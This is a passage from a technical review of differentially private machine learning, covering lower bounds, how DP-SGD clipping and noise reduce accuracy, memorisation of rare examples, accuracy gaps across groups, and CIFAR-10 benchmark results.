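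These results require the number of parameters to be at least on the order of n² log n, which is about a billion for 10,000 examples. The best private excess loss is about √d/(εn), where d is now the number of parameters, and at this size it is above 1/ε. So in the worst case, a private learner with ε = 1 can learn almost nothing. *On Traceability in ℓ_p Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2025) extends the results to other ways of measuring the length of parameter vectors. Its bounds also apply only when the required accuracy is well beyond what a private learner could reach.

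The number of identifiable examples does not have to grow with the dataset, because a learner can pick about 1/α² examples at random and ignore the rest. With a million examples and α = 0.01, it would use about 10,000 of them, or 1%. But privacy requires more than limiting the total information retained, because each person would still have a 1% chance of exposure, and the method would satisfy differential privacy only with a δ of around 0.01.

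Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about memorisation. They proved that for every learning algorithm there is another that does not memorise and has a comparable generalisation error, the difference between the loss on new data and the loss on the training data, on any distribution. Attias and colleagues require a low loss, which a small generalisation error does not guarantee, so the results are compatible.

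Liu and colleagues strengthened part of this result. Suppose the conditional mutual information is small compared with n, and n is large enough. If an attack has some probability of flagging at least 60% of the training examples, then with almost the same probability it also flags more than 59% of an equal number of fresh examples. Such an attack is of little use for telling which examples were in the training set.

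### How closely real data resemble these tasks

In their tasks, Brown and colleagues assume, as Feldman does in his label model, that examples from one subpopulation do not help with another. They acknowledge that this is a major simplification for language and images. They expect weaker versions of their results to hold without it, as long as examples mix useful and irrelevant details and the learner cannot tell which are which.

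Feldman and colleagues argue that language models face many problems of this kind. A language model predicts the next token from a representation of the preceding text, and it represents passages with similar meanings close together. These passages form clusters, many of them rare, and the model must recognise each rare one from a few examples. The Gaussian task is therefore a reasonable model of part of the problem, but nobody has measured the relevant λ and d for a real language model and derived a bound from them.

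The bounds also depend on what information the learner has before training on the private data. A learner given the distribution in advance could ignore its training examples and retain nothing about them. A learner given only a list of the features that matter could discard the rest, which would reduce d and therefore the accuracy lost to privacy.

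## Analyses of the training algorithm: what clipping and noise do to learning

DP-SGD can lose more accuracy than privacy requires, because clipping and noise each distort the gradient. Clipping reduces the influence of examples with large gradients, which biases the average gradient, and a larger batch does not remove this bias. Noise does not bias the gradient in any direction, but it disturbs every parameter at every step.

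### How clipping biases the gradient

Suppose a model has one parameter and a batch has ten examples. Nine common examples each have a gradient of −1, and one rare example, which the model gets badly wrong, has a gradient of +12, so the average is +0.3. With a clipping length of 1, the rare gradient shrinks to +1 and the average becomes −0.8. The update now moves the parameter in the wrong direction and raises the average loss.

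Rare examples often have large gradients because, with cross-entropy loss, the gradient grows with the probability the model assigns to wrong labels. A model learns common cases first, so later in training the largest gradients tend to come from the cases it still gets wrong. In ordinary SGD, these examples dominate the update, and clipping removes most of their extra weight.

Watson, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *Inference and Interference*, observed that at standard settings most gradients are longer than the clipping length throughout training. If all of them are, every example pushes equally hard. For this case they proved that the clipped average still has a component of at least

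C(1 − R/2)

in the direction of the true average gradient. Here C is the clipping length, and R is the variance of the examples' gradients divided by the squared length of their average. If the gradients mostly agree and R is 0.5, the component is at least 0.75C. In the ten-example batch R is about 169, so the bound guarantees nothing.

*On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reached a similar conclusion for networks of any architecture. Ordinary gradient descent on the full dataset, with very small steps, never raises the training loss. With clipping, the loss can rise because clipping changes the relative weights of the examples.

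Some of this bias is unavoidable, since any private learner has to limit the influence of a single rare example. But clipping also reduces the combined influence of fifty examples that share an uncommon pattern, even though differential privacy allows a model to learn that pattern.

### How large the noise is

With noise multiplier σ and batch size L, the noise that DP-SGD adds to the average gradient over d parameters has a length of about

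σC√d/L.

The average of the clipped gradients is never longer than the clipping length, C. In the *VaultGemma* run, which used batches of about 518,000 sequences, the noise is about 0.04 times C. With the same noise multiplier and a batch of 1,000, it would be about 19 times C. The ratio of noise to gradient is higher in both cases, because the examples' gradients partly cancel, which makes their average shorter than C. To process the *VaultGemma* batches, Google's engineers used 2,048 chips, each of which worked through 64 rounds of four sequences per update.

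Noise from different steps also partly cancels. Over T steps with learning rate η, gradients that point in the same direction move the parameters by an amount proportional to ηT, while the noise moves them by an amount proportional to η√T. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps therefore leaves the movement from the gradients unchanged and divides the movement from the noise by √2. Bu and colleagues analysed the limit of very small steps and concluded that clipping affects training there but noise does not. When they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with a small learning rate, the loss curves for different noise multipliers were nearly the same.

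They keep the noise multiplier fixed, so the privacy loss grows with the number of steps, T. At a fixed privacy budget, the multiplier has to grow roughly as √T, which offsets the cancellation, so taking smaller steps does not make the noise harmless.

Batch size matters when the noise multiplier σ is small, because ε then no longer grows in proportion to q√T/σ, where q is the fraction of the data in each batch. If this proportionality always held, the noise averaged over a whole run would depend only on ε and the size of the dataset, because a smaller batch uses each example less often and so would need a smaller noise multiplier.

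### A minimum noise multiplier for DP-SGD

Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, calculated how small the noise multiplier can be before strong privacy becomes impossible. They assume the usual worst-case attacker, who can subtract the clipped gradients of all other examples from every noisy update. This leaves only noise, unless the target's record was in the training data, in which case one of the M updates in a single pass over the data also contains its clipped gradient.

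The attacker knows the direction of this gradient and can ignore the noise in every other direction. The remaining noise has standard deviation σC, and the gradient has length at most C. Training cannot filter out noise this way because the directions that matter are unknown in advance, so each update includes noise in all d directions.

After rescaling, the attacker has M random numbers from a standard normal distribution, one of which may be shifted upwards by 1/σ. The largest of M unshifted numbers is typically no more than about √(2 ln M). If the shift is larger than this, the attacker can often detect the record just by looking at the largest number. Strong privacy therefore requires

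σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M).

Below this threshold, if a record is present, the attacker detects it at least half the time. The false alarm rate is at most 1/√(4π ln M), which is under 10% for 5,000 updates. The threshold falls very slowly as the number of updates grows, from 0.24 at 5,000 to 0.17 at 23 million.

The proof covers batches made by shuffling the data and dividing it up. Ertan and van Dijk extend it to the random sampling used in standard DP-SGD. The threshold is the same there, but the attacker's guaranteed advantage is about 37% smaller because some examples never enter a batch. Ertan and van Dijk also note that many developers shuffle their data but report a privacy budget calculated for random sampling, although shuffling gives weaker guarantees.

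To measure how much this noise reduces accuracy, they trained ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 with the noise multiplier set to the threshold. The table gives their results after 25 passes over the data and the resulting noise length for each setting.

| Batch size | Noise multiplier | Noise length ÷ clipping length | Accuracy without clipping or noise | Accuracy with DP-SGD |
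|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 7.5 | 82.2% | 43.4% |
| 512 | 0.33 | 2.1 | 79.5% | 61.9% |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 54.5% | 48.3% |

The loss of accuracy shrinks from 39 to 6 percentage points as the noise gets smaller. But the largest batch size allows only about 300 updates in 25 passes through the data, too few for even the network trained without privacy to learn well. Private accuracy is highest at the middle batch size.

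These figures come with almost no formal privacy. At a batch size of 128, ε is at least 19.5 after one pass and at least 219 after 25, so a meaningful guarantee would require much more noise. However, Ertan and van Dijk chose most settings to suit ordinary training and adjusted only the clipping length for private training, so better settings would probably recover some accuracy.

The theorem covers only DP-SGD under this attacker, so another private learning algorithm might use noise more efficiently. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to the assumed attacker rather than to DP-SGD itself. The theorem restricts only the noise multiplier, so larger batches can still reduce the ratio of noise to batch size.

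### Whether clipping or noise does more damage

Watson and colleagues tested clipping and noise separately, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the settings of a private run at ε = 1. Noise alone, with a multiplier of 2.4, did not reduce the final accuracy, but clipping alone, to a length of 1, reduced it substantially. They argue that unclipped gradients can become long enough to correct the errors that noise introduces, and that clipping prevents this, which makes the combination in DP-SGD worse than either distortion alone.

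This comparison probably overstates the harm from biased gradients. All the runs used the same learning rate, and clipping shortens the steps as well as changing their direction, so some of the loss may come only from slower training. A higher learning rate would lengthen the steps, but in DP-SGD it would also amplify the noise.

In another experiment, Watson and colleagues switched between ordinary SGD and DP-SGD partway through training. A run using only DP-SGD had a total ε of about 7. Final accuracy depended mainly on which algorithm came second. Accuracy fell after a switch from SGD to DP-SGD and recovered after a switch from DP-SGD to SGD. This contradicts an earlier conjecture that DP-SGD does most of its damage in the first steps, by steering the network towards a poor solution.

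They also moved a trained network a fixed distance in each of 100 random directions, and the loss rose rapidly every time. This is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' explanation that most noise does little harm because the loss hardly changes in most directions. But Li and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained language model, and their explanation may not hold for image classifiers trained from scratch.

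### Why unusual patterns suffer most

Two theoretical papers from 2026 analyse what a two-layer convolutional network learns under DP-SGD. The network applies the same filters to each patch of an input. Each input has two patches, one with a clear feature of its class and one with random variation.

In the model of Zhang and colleagues, the random variation has a different structure in each class, so it also contains information about the label. A network can recognise a typical handwritten 3 by its overall shape, but for a badly written one it may have to rely on quirks memorised from similar examples. Zhang and colleagues call an input long-tailed if its variation closely matches what an ordinary network has memorised. Such inputs are atypical, but they do not have to belong to a rare subpopulation, as they do in Feldman's model.

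Zhang and colleagues show how DP-SGD slows memorisation. At each step, a filter aligns more closely with the variation in a training example, and the change is larger when the model is less sure of the right label. Clipping multiplies this growth by a factor below 1, and noise disrupts the remaining alignment. Their bound on the training loss contains a term that further training cannot remove. This term grows with the noise and with √d, where d is now the number of coordinates in a patch, and it is larger for classes with fewer examples.

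The paper then bounds the error on new inputs. The network can classify an input correctly if either the clear feature or the memorised variation is strong enough. Noise affects the feature mainly along one direction but can affect the memorised variation along all d directions, so its effect on the variation can be up to about √d times as large. The bound for long-tailed inputs therefore rises much faster as noise increases. In ordinary training, more distinctive variation lowers this bound, but enough noise removes that benefit.

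These are upper bounds, so they do not by themselves prove that the error is higher on long-tailed inputs, but the experiments provide further evidence. On synthetic data with d = 1,000, five classes and 500 training examples, private networks classified well only when the clear feature was strong, while ordinary networks did well even when it was almost absent, if the variation was distinctive enough.

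Zhang and colleagues also trained private networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, for 20 passes over the data with batches of 256. They ranked the test images by how much each added to its class's variability. Ordinary networks were about equally accurate on the most and least unusual images, whereas private networks were clearly less accurate on the most unusual ones. The ranking is only a rough substitute for measuring memorisation. They used a single learning rate and clipping length, so better settings might have reduced the difference.

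Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, explain why some groups lose more accuracy than others. They define a group's feature-to-noise ratio, F, as the length of its clear feature divided by the standard deviation of the added noise. If a group makes up a fraction γ of the data, the part of its loss bound that comes from privacy is proportional to

1/(ΛγF).

The factor Λ measures how much of a group's gradients remains after clipping, and is smaller for groups with longer gradients. If two groups have the same Λ, but one is a quarter as common and has a feature half as strong, its bound is eight times as large. Xu and Chen also proved a lower bound on the expected loss that, with enough data, rises as γ and F fall, so the inequality between groups is not just a result of loose upper bounds.

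To test the effect of group size, researchers trained private networks on MNIST at ε = 3, with 3,000 examples of every class except one.

| Examples of the remaining class | Accuracy on that class |
|---|---|
| 100 | 71% |
| 500 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 96% |
| 3,000 | 97% |

In another test, they weakened the features by adding background around each image and shrinking the result to the original size. When background made up 75% of the image, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% on MNIST and from 58% to 46% on CIFAR-10. Networks trained without privacy also do worse with fewer examples or smaller objects, so privacy may not account for all of these drops.

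### When public pretraining stops helping

At a fixed privacy budget, the privacy part of Xu and Chen's bound grows as √T, so longer training increases the loss from noise. Public pretraining can reduce this loss if the features it learns suit the private data, because the network then needs fewer private steps.

Xu and Chen model a mismatch between pretraining and private fine-tuning by rotating the features through an angle. Their bound on the final loss includes the loss at the start of fine-tuning, which rises with the angle. If the rotation is large enough that the pretrained network starts with a higher loss than a randomly initialised one, pretraining can make the final result worse.

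They tested this by pretraining on ordinary images and fine-tuning privately on rotated ones.

| Rotation | MNIST | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 70% | 91% |
| 22.5° | 97% | 59% | 66% |
| 45° | 94% | 51% | 43% |
| 67.5° | 94% | 49% | 37% |

ResNet-18 had the highest accuracy on unrotated CIFAR-10 images and the lowest at rotations of 45° or more. This supports the prediction that a mismatch reduces the benefit of pretraining. Showing that pretraining became harmful would require a comparison with private networks trained from scratch on the same rotated images.

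### When noise improves accuracy

In *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD*, Shi, Wang and colleagues construct a task on which noisy gradient descent generalises better than ordinary gradient descent. They also use a two-layer convolutional network and inputs with two patches, but the random variation in their data is unrelated to the label, so memorising it is useless.

The result depends on the network's activation function, which is nearly flat for weak inputs and becomes linear above a threshold. A filter that responds weakly to the signal gets almost no gradient, so it hardly improves. When the signal is weak compared with the random variation, ordinary gradient descent fits the training data by memorising the variation, and its error on new data stays at 11% or more. Added noise can push some filters above the threshold for the signal, and they then learn it quickly. If training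 stops at the right time, the error on new data is at most 1%.

This happens only within a range of signal-to-noise ratios. Shi and colleagues define the ratio as the length of the signal divided by the typical length of the random variation. Both methods learn the signal when it is stronger than this range, and both fail when it is weaker. The theorem also requires very high-dimensional inputs, a low activation threshold and suitable values for the learning rate and the noise. The algorithm adds noise but does not clip gradients, so the result does not cover the bias from clipping.

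In simulations with 1,000 examples and 2,000 dimensions per patch, noisy and ordinary gradient descent were about equally accurate when the signal-to-noise ratio was 0.22. At a ratio of 0.045, noisy gradient descent was 95% accurate and ordinary gradient descent 75%. The privacy of these runs may have been weak. With the simulation's settings and δ = 10⁻⁵, Shi and colleagues' bound gives an ε of about 10 after 10 steps and 42 after 100.

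Zhang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because the variation in their data helps to identify the class. Suppressing memorisation improves accuracy when the memorised details are irrelevant and reduces it when they are the best available evidence. Even when it improves accuracy, private training has no advantage over the best non-private method, since non-private training can also add noise to gradient descent.

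### Attempts to repair the algorithm

One approach is to change the clipping. A longer clipping length leaves more gradients intact but increases the noise in the same proportion. Bu and colleagues found that this had little effect on accuracy but made the model's confidence in its predictions much more realistic. They also describe automatic clipping, which divides each gradient by its length plus a small constant. This removes the need to choose a clipping length, but the bias remains because all examples have nearly equal influence. Xu and Chen note that researchers have also proposed adaptive clipping rules to help the groups that lose the most accuracy.

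Pruning removes some of the network's parameters, so DP-SGD adds noise to fewer coordinates. Keeping a quarter of the parameters halves the length of the noise vector. Watson and colleagues found that pruning also reduced the harm from clipping in ordinary SGD, and that it raised the accuracy of private ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by about 23% at ε = 1. However, they chose which parameters to remove by training without privacy on CIFAR-10, so the privacy guarantee does not cover that choice. Accuracy also improved when they used CIFAR-100 to make the choice instead, which avoids this problem if CIFAR-100 is public.

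Xu and Chen instead freeze the smallest parameters at several points during private training. They select these parameters using only the private model's current values, so the selection uses no additional privacy budget. Freezing 77% of the parameters in a small network raised accuracy on MNIST from 95.11% to 96.71% at ε = 1. This removed about a third of the errors, but private networks were already accurate on MNIST.

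## Controlled experiments: which cases a private model gets wrong

The long-tail model and the analyses of DP-SGD both imply that private networks lose accuracy mostly on rare and unusual cases. This is hard to test because a private network is usually a weaker classifier overall, and any weak classifier does worst on hard cases, even if it was trained without privacy.

### Examples that need a loose privacy budget

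Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, ranked images by how strong the privacy guarantee can be before networks stop classifying them correctly. They trained networks with DP-SGD at different values of ε. An image's score is the smallest ε at which a network classifies it correctly, provided that 90% of the networks with a larger ε also do. Without this condition, an odd image could look typical because one very noisy network classified it correctly by chance.

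They compared the ranking with four other measures of how typical an image is:

- the size of the smallest change to the image that makes a network classify it differently
- how much a trained network's output for the image shifts after further training on other data
- how closely networks of different sizes agree about the image
- how confident those networks are

The five rankings were strongly correlated, and they roughly matched human judgement. In an online study, 400 people looked at grids of nine images from one class and picked the best or the worst example. The images they picked as worst tended to rank low on every measure.

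A blurred or mislabelled image is hard for any network, so we can learn little about privacy from the correlation alone. The images that the rankings place differently are more informative. Carlini and colleagues looked for images in the lowest quarter of the privacy ranking but the top half of the other rankings. Among the handwritten 1s in MNIST, this search picked out every 1 with serifs. These images are easy for ordinary networks, so private training must be what makes them hard.

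A different search found images that ordinary networks classify confidently after training on them, but that rank low on the privacy measure and are easy to push into another class. In Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, some of these are labelled "shirt" but look like dresses or shorts. Many are probably labelling errors, so a private network loses little accuracy by failing to learn them. They resemble the useless outliers in Feldman's model, unlike the serif 1s, which resemble his useful rare subpopulations.

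However, the serif 1s are a group of images, not single records, so the experiment does not show whether the privacy guarantee or DP-SGD caused the errors.

### What memorised examples contribute

Carlini and colleagues also retrained networks with one MNIST image left out and found no measurable effect on any test image. Such effects are hard to detect this way because training is random, so one needs many networks for each omitted image. Estimating the effect of each of 50,000 images with a standard error of 0.1 takes around 5 million training runs.

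In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang estimated the memorisation of every training image at once:

1. Choose a random 70% of the training set and train a network on it.
2. Repeat this thousands of times with new random subsets (4,000 times for MNIST and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 for ImageNet).
3. For each training image, divide the networks into those that trained on it and those that did not.
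4. Subtract the share of the second group that classify the image correctly from the share of the first. The difference is the image's memorisation score.
5. For each test image, do the same subtraction using accuracy on the test image. The difference is the training image's influence on that test image.

Every network contributes to the estimate for every image, so the number of runs does not have to grow with the dataset. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 have trained on any given image and 1,200 have not, which keeps the standard error below 0.02. However, the scores apply to training sets 30% smaller than the original, in which an image is more likely to be the only one of its kind.

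On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, 18,099 of the 50,000 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, about 32% scored at least 0.3. Removing that 32% and retraining lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images therefore contributed more to test accuracy than random images did, even though some were mislabelled.

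Removing unusual images from the training set only roughly approximates private training, because a private network still trains on those images and can learn whatever they have in common with others.

The influence scores test Feldman's theory more closely, because the theory requires single training examples to support predictions on similar new cases. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs of one training image and one test image from the same class, in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

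| Dataset | Pairs | Test images in these pairs | Share of test set | Test images that depend on only one training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 | 0.3% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.9% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.9% | 1,298 |

They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images in these pairs, which make up at most 2% of the training set. Test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. The removed images had improved accuracy almost entirely by each helping with one or two particular test images, as the long-tail model assumes.

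Some of this benefit comes from how the datasets were assembled. Nearly all pairs with an influence above 0.4 were near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are especially common in CIFAR-100. In real use, a network would rarely receive a near-copy of a training image. But more than 80% of the pairs had lower influence, and most of these showed similar objects in separate photographs.

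Feldman and Zhang also tried a method that needed less computation. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its earlier layers fixed and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Only 38 training images then had memorisation scores above 0.25. The earlier layers had already memorised the rest, so making only the last layer private would protect little if the other layers had trained on the same data.

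None of these networks were private. The experiments show that ordinary networks gain accuracy from single examples, which a network with a small ε could not do. They do not measure how much of a private network's accuracy loss comes from this inability.

### Which groups lose accuracy

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, compared private and ordinary networks on groups of different sizes. They trained a gender classifier on 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned faces and 500 of darker-skinned ones, and private training reduced accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. For a separate age classifier, they divided people into 72 groups by age, gender and skin colour. The private network tended to be less accurate on the smaller groups, and accuracy fell most in the groups where the ordinary network was least accurate.

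The same pattern appeared in images of animals and plants. At ε = 4.67, a private classifier nearly matched the ordinary one on the largest classes, such as birds (20,574 images), but did much worse on the smallest, with as few as 1,119 images. Class size was not the only factor, since both classifiers did well on reptiles despite having relatively few images of them.

Overall accuracy can hide such losses. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained language models to predict the next word in Reddit posts. The private and ordinary models were both right about 18% of the time, but the private ones used a narrower range of words. They were less accurate for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words and more accurate for users with very small ones.

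The clearest numbers come from an MNIST experiment that cut the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 images of each other digit.

| Training | Accuracy on 8s |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% |
| Clipping only | 93% |
| Noise only | 93% |
| Clipping and noise (ε = 6.2) | 77% |

Accuracy on 2s, a digit with the full number of images, fell only from 99% to 98% under private training. Clipping and noise together lowered accuracy on the 8s by 20 points, far more than the sum of their separate effects. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. After 60 passes through the data, the gradients for the 8s still averaged about 110 units in length before clipping, ten times the average for the common digits. Clipping reduced each of them to a length of at most 1.

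Group size thus predicts where these networks lost accuracy, but that is weak evidence that the loss was unavoidable. Differential privacy strictly limits what a model can learn from one record or a few, but 500 records is far more than a few. Some unusual ways of writing an 8 may have appeared only once or twice among them, but that can hardly explain an error rate of 23%. Xu and Chen's private networks reached 93% accuracy on an MNIST class with 500 examples, at the stricter budget of ε = 3, although their other classes were also smaller.

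The experiment with tweets supports the same conclusion. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained networks to classify tweets as positive or negative, using 60,000 in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. To speed up training, they gave 90% of the tweets an emoji that revealed both the sentiment and the dialect. The private networks classified the larger group almost perfectly but lost much more accuracy on the smaller one. Hundreds of examples of an obvious clue should be enough for a good private learner, so most of this loss probably came from the training method.

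### Comparing models of equal accuracy

In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, Berrada, De and colleagues (2023) argued that large accuracy gaps between groups result from poor overall accuracy, which better private training can fix. They pretrained a network on 14 million public images and fine-tuned it privately on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model scores a random X-ray with a condition higher than a random one without it. The private network reached an AUC of 79.5% at ε = 8, compared with 81.1% for the non-private one.

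The gap for each group of patients is the overall AUC minus the group's AUC, averaged over 20 training runs. The gaps for groups defined by age, sex, race and insurance were about the same with and without privacy. In small groups, the difference in gap between the private and non-private networks varied more but was close to zero on average. The largest gaps were wider at stricter privacy budgets than at ε = 8.

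These patient groups are not subpopulations in Feldman's sense. Pneumonia may look much the same on an X-ray whatever the patient's insurance, so a network can learn to recognise it in one group from examples in another. A rare disease, or an unusual form of a common one, would be a harder test.

Berrada and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10. A private network at ε = 8 was 81% accurate, compared with 93% for an ordinary one, and had larger gaps in accuracy between classes. When they stopped ordinary training early, at about 80% accuracy, the gaps were similar to the private network's. Throughout training, private networks were at least as accurate on cats, the hardest class, as ordinary networks with the same overall accuracy.

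This comparison shows that private training did not affect particular classes disproportionately when all had the same number of images. It does not rule out that memorising less reduces accuracy, because a network stopped early has also memorised less. Class averages also do not show what happens to rare subpopulations within a class. For someone whom the private model misclassifies, the relevant comparison is with the 93% network.

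Removing the influential training images from CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, while private training on CIFAR-10 lowered it by 12 points, even though CIFAR-10 has ten times as many images per class. This suggests that one-of-a-kind images explain only part of the accuracy lost to private training. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ and the influence threshold misses weaker effects.

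Private networks also differ from undertrained ones. Excluding cats and birds, the class with the lowest accuracy was deer when ε was below about 4 and dogs when it was higher. The order of the classes did not change in this way in ordinary training. Private networks also varied more between runs. Some predicted "dog" too often and "cat" too rarely, and others did the reverse, so an accuracy gap from a single private run may be partly due to chance. Averaging the parameters over recent training steps removed much of this variation.

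When Berrada and colleagues removed images from one class, their results moved closer to those of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov. With a quarter or half of the car images, private networks at ε = 8 were as accurate on cars as ordinary networks with the same overall accuracy, but with a tenth they were much less accurate. With a tenth of the cat images, about 500, the private network never predicted "cat", although its overall accuracy was still about 75%. Severe imbalance can therefore reduce accuracy on a class by more than weaker overall performance explains, and how severe it must be depends on how hard the class is.

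Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether private training specifically suppresses memorisation. They used synthetic data so that they could measure a network's response to the clear feature of a class separately from its response to the irregular variation in the training examples. In an ordinary network, the two responses were about equally strong. In a private one, the response to the variation was far weaker than the response to the feature, and even fell below zero. This is good evidence that private training specifically affects memorisation, though nobody can separate the feature from the variation so cleanly in real photographs.

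### Whether better tuning removes the gaps

Many early experiments used settings that worked well for ordinary networks. In 2023, de Oliveira and colleagues reported that private training need not widen the gaps between groups if developers choose the settings specifically for it. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested this claim in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, using six datasets at ε = 5. Four were tables of personal data, used for tasks such as predicting income or bar exam results. The others were CelebA and a version of MNIST with about 90% of the 8s removed. The team tried 384 combinations of settings for each of the three smaller tables and 150 for each of the other three datasets.

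When the settings were chosen for ordinary training, private training reduced overall accuracy on all six datasets and significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four. Choosing the settings for private training improved overall accuracy on every dataset, but had mixed effects on the gaps.

| Dataset | Did privacy widen the accuracy gap? | Did tuning narrow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | yes | yes |
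| LSAC (bar exam) | no | yes |
| Compas (re-arrest) | yes | yes, back to the level without privacy |
| ACSEmployment (employment) | no | no |
| CelebA (gender) | yes | no |
| MNIST (digits) | yes | no |

Poor tuning explains some, but not all, of the reported disparity. Settings that gave high overall accuracy also tended to give smaller disparities, so developers rarely have to choose between the two. Tuning on private data also reveals some information about that data, which Demelius and colleagues did not count towards ε.

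Part of the disagreement between earlier papers comes from how they measured accuracy. On the income data, privacy widened the gap in ordinary accuracy but not in AUC, while the reverse happened on the employment data. De Oliveira and colleagues used AUC, as Berrada and colleagues did for the X-rays, so their results do not show that gaps in ordinary accuracy would also stay the same.

Demelius and colleagues also tested DPSGD-Global-Adapt, a variant of DP-SGD that shrinks all gradients by the same factor. This preserves the direction of their average better than clipping each one separately. After tuning, the variant had a smaller accuracy gap than standard DP-SGD on CelebA and MNIST, the two image datasets where tuning alone had not helped. Both methods used the same ε, so at least some of the remaining gap on those two datasets came from the algorithm. The variant did not significantly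 change the gap on the other four datasets after tuning.

### Different budgets for different people

In all of these experiments, small groups differ from large ones in more than their privacy. They supply less data, and their data may be harder to learn from. Researchers can vary the protection without changing the amount of data by giving people different privacy budgets.

*INO-SGD* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) divided MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 among several data owners, each with different classes and a separate privacy budget ε. An existing method, IDP-SGD, gives an owner stronger protection either by sampling their examples less often or by clipping their gradients to a shorter length. Networks trained this way were less accurate on the classes of owners with stricter budgets, even though the classes were about the same size.

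Tian and colleagues trace this to an imbalance in the gradients. Suppose owner 1 has a stricter budget than owner 2. Let q be the rate at which training samples an owner's examples, n the number of examples, C the clipping length and θ the angle between the two owners' total gradients. With small enough steps, training reduces the expected loss for both owners if

1 + cos θ · (q₂n₂C₂)/(q₁n₁C₁)

is greater than a positive number that depends on the problem. If the owners have equal amounts of data and equal sampling rates, but C₂ is four times C₁ and cos θ is −0.5, the expression equals −1. An update that helps owner 2 can then make predictions worse for owner 1. On CIFAR-10, the privacy budget ran out before the network had recovered from this early setback.

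In medicine, people with a stigmatised disease are likely to ask for the strongest privacy protection. If they do, the resulting model may be worst at recognising that disease in later patients.

Tian and colleagues propose INO-SGD, which sorts each batch by loss and gives less weight to the examples that the network already handles well. These come mostly from owners with looser privacy budgets. INO-SGD limits the total reduction so that adding one person's example still cannot change the sum of the gradients by more than that person's clipping length. Everyone's ε therefore stays the same.

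INO-SGD raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points on the classes held by owners with stricter privacy requirements. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy on the other owners' classes fell moderately, but overall accuracy stayed level or rose slightly.

Tian and colleagues regard this imbalance as a separate problem from the usual effect of DP-SGD on small groups. Their experiment shows that reducing a group's influence on training is enough to lower accuracy on that group, even when its data are plentiful. INO-SGD recovered 10 points with the same privacy budgets, so those points had been lost because of how IDP-SGD used the budgets. The classes were not rare, so the experiment does not test what a network loses by not memorising single examples.

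## Benchmark experiments: accuracy at different budgets, with more data and with public pretraining

The reasoning about INO-SGD's gains also applies to ten years of results on public image datasets. If a new method is more accurate with the same ε, δ and training data, that part of the earlier loss was avoidable. The remaining gap between private and ordinary training is an upper limit on the unavoidable loss, because a later method may narrow it.

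Most of these results are for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. In the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results below, δ is 10⁻⁵ unless stated otherwise, and the privacy unit is one image.

### Handcrafted features against deep networks

Abadi and colleagues reached 67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, 70% at ε = 4 and 73% at ε = 8, compared with about 80% for the same network without privacy. They treated CIFAR-100 as public data and used it to train the convolutional layers, which detect local patterns such as edges. They then trained only the upper layers on the private CIFAR-10 images. On the much easier MNIST digits, they used no extra data and reached 97% at ε = 8, compared with 98.3% without privacy.

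Private networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone did worse. By 2020 the best had reached 66.2% accuracy, at ε = 7.53. Tramèr and Boneh (2020), in *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, beat this with a much older approach. They passed each image through ScatterNet, a set of filters that respond to patterns at several scales and angles. The filters are not learned from the data, so applying them uses none of the privacy budget. They then used DP-SGD to train a simple classifier on the filters' output.

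| Model at ε = 3, no extra data | Private accuracy |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 59.2% |
| Handcrafted features and a linear classifier | 67.0% |
| Handcrafted features and a small network | 69.3% |

The linear classifier reaches only 71.1% accuracy without privacy, so private training lowered its accuracy by about 4 percentage points. A deep network can do far better than 71% in ordinary training, but it lost that advantage when trained privately at this budget.

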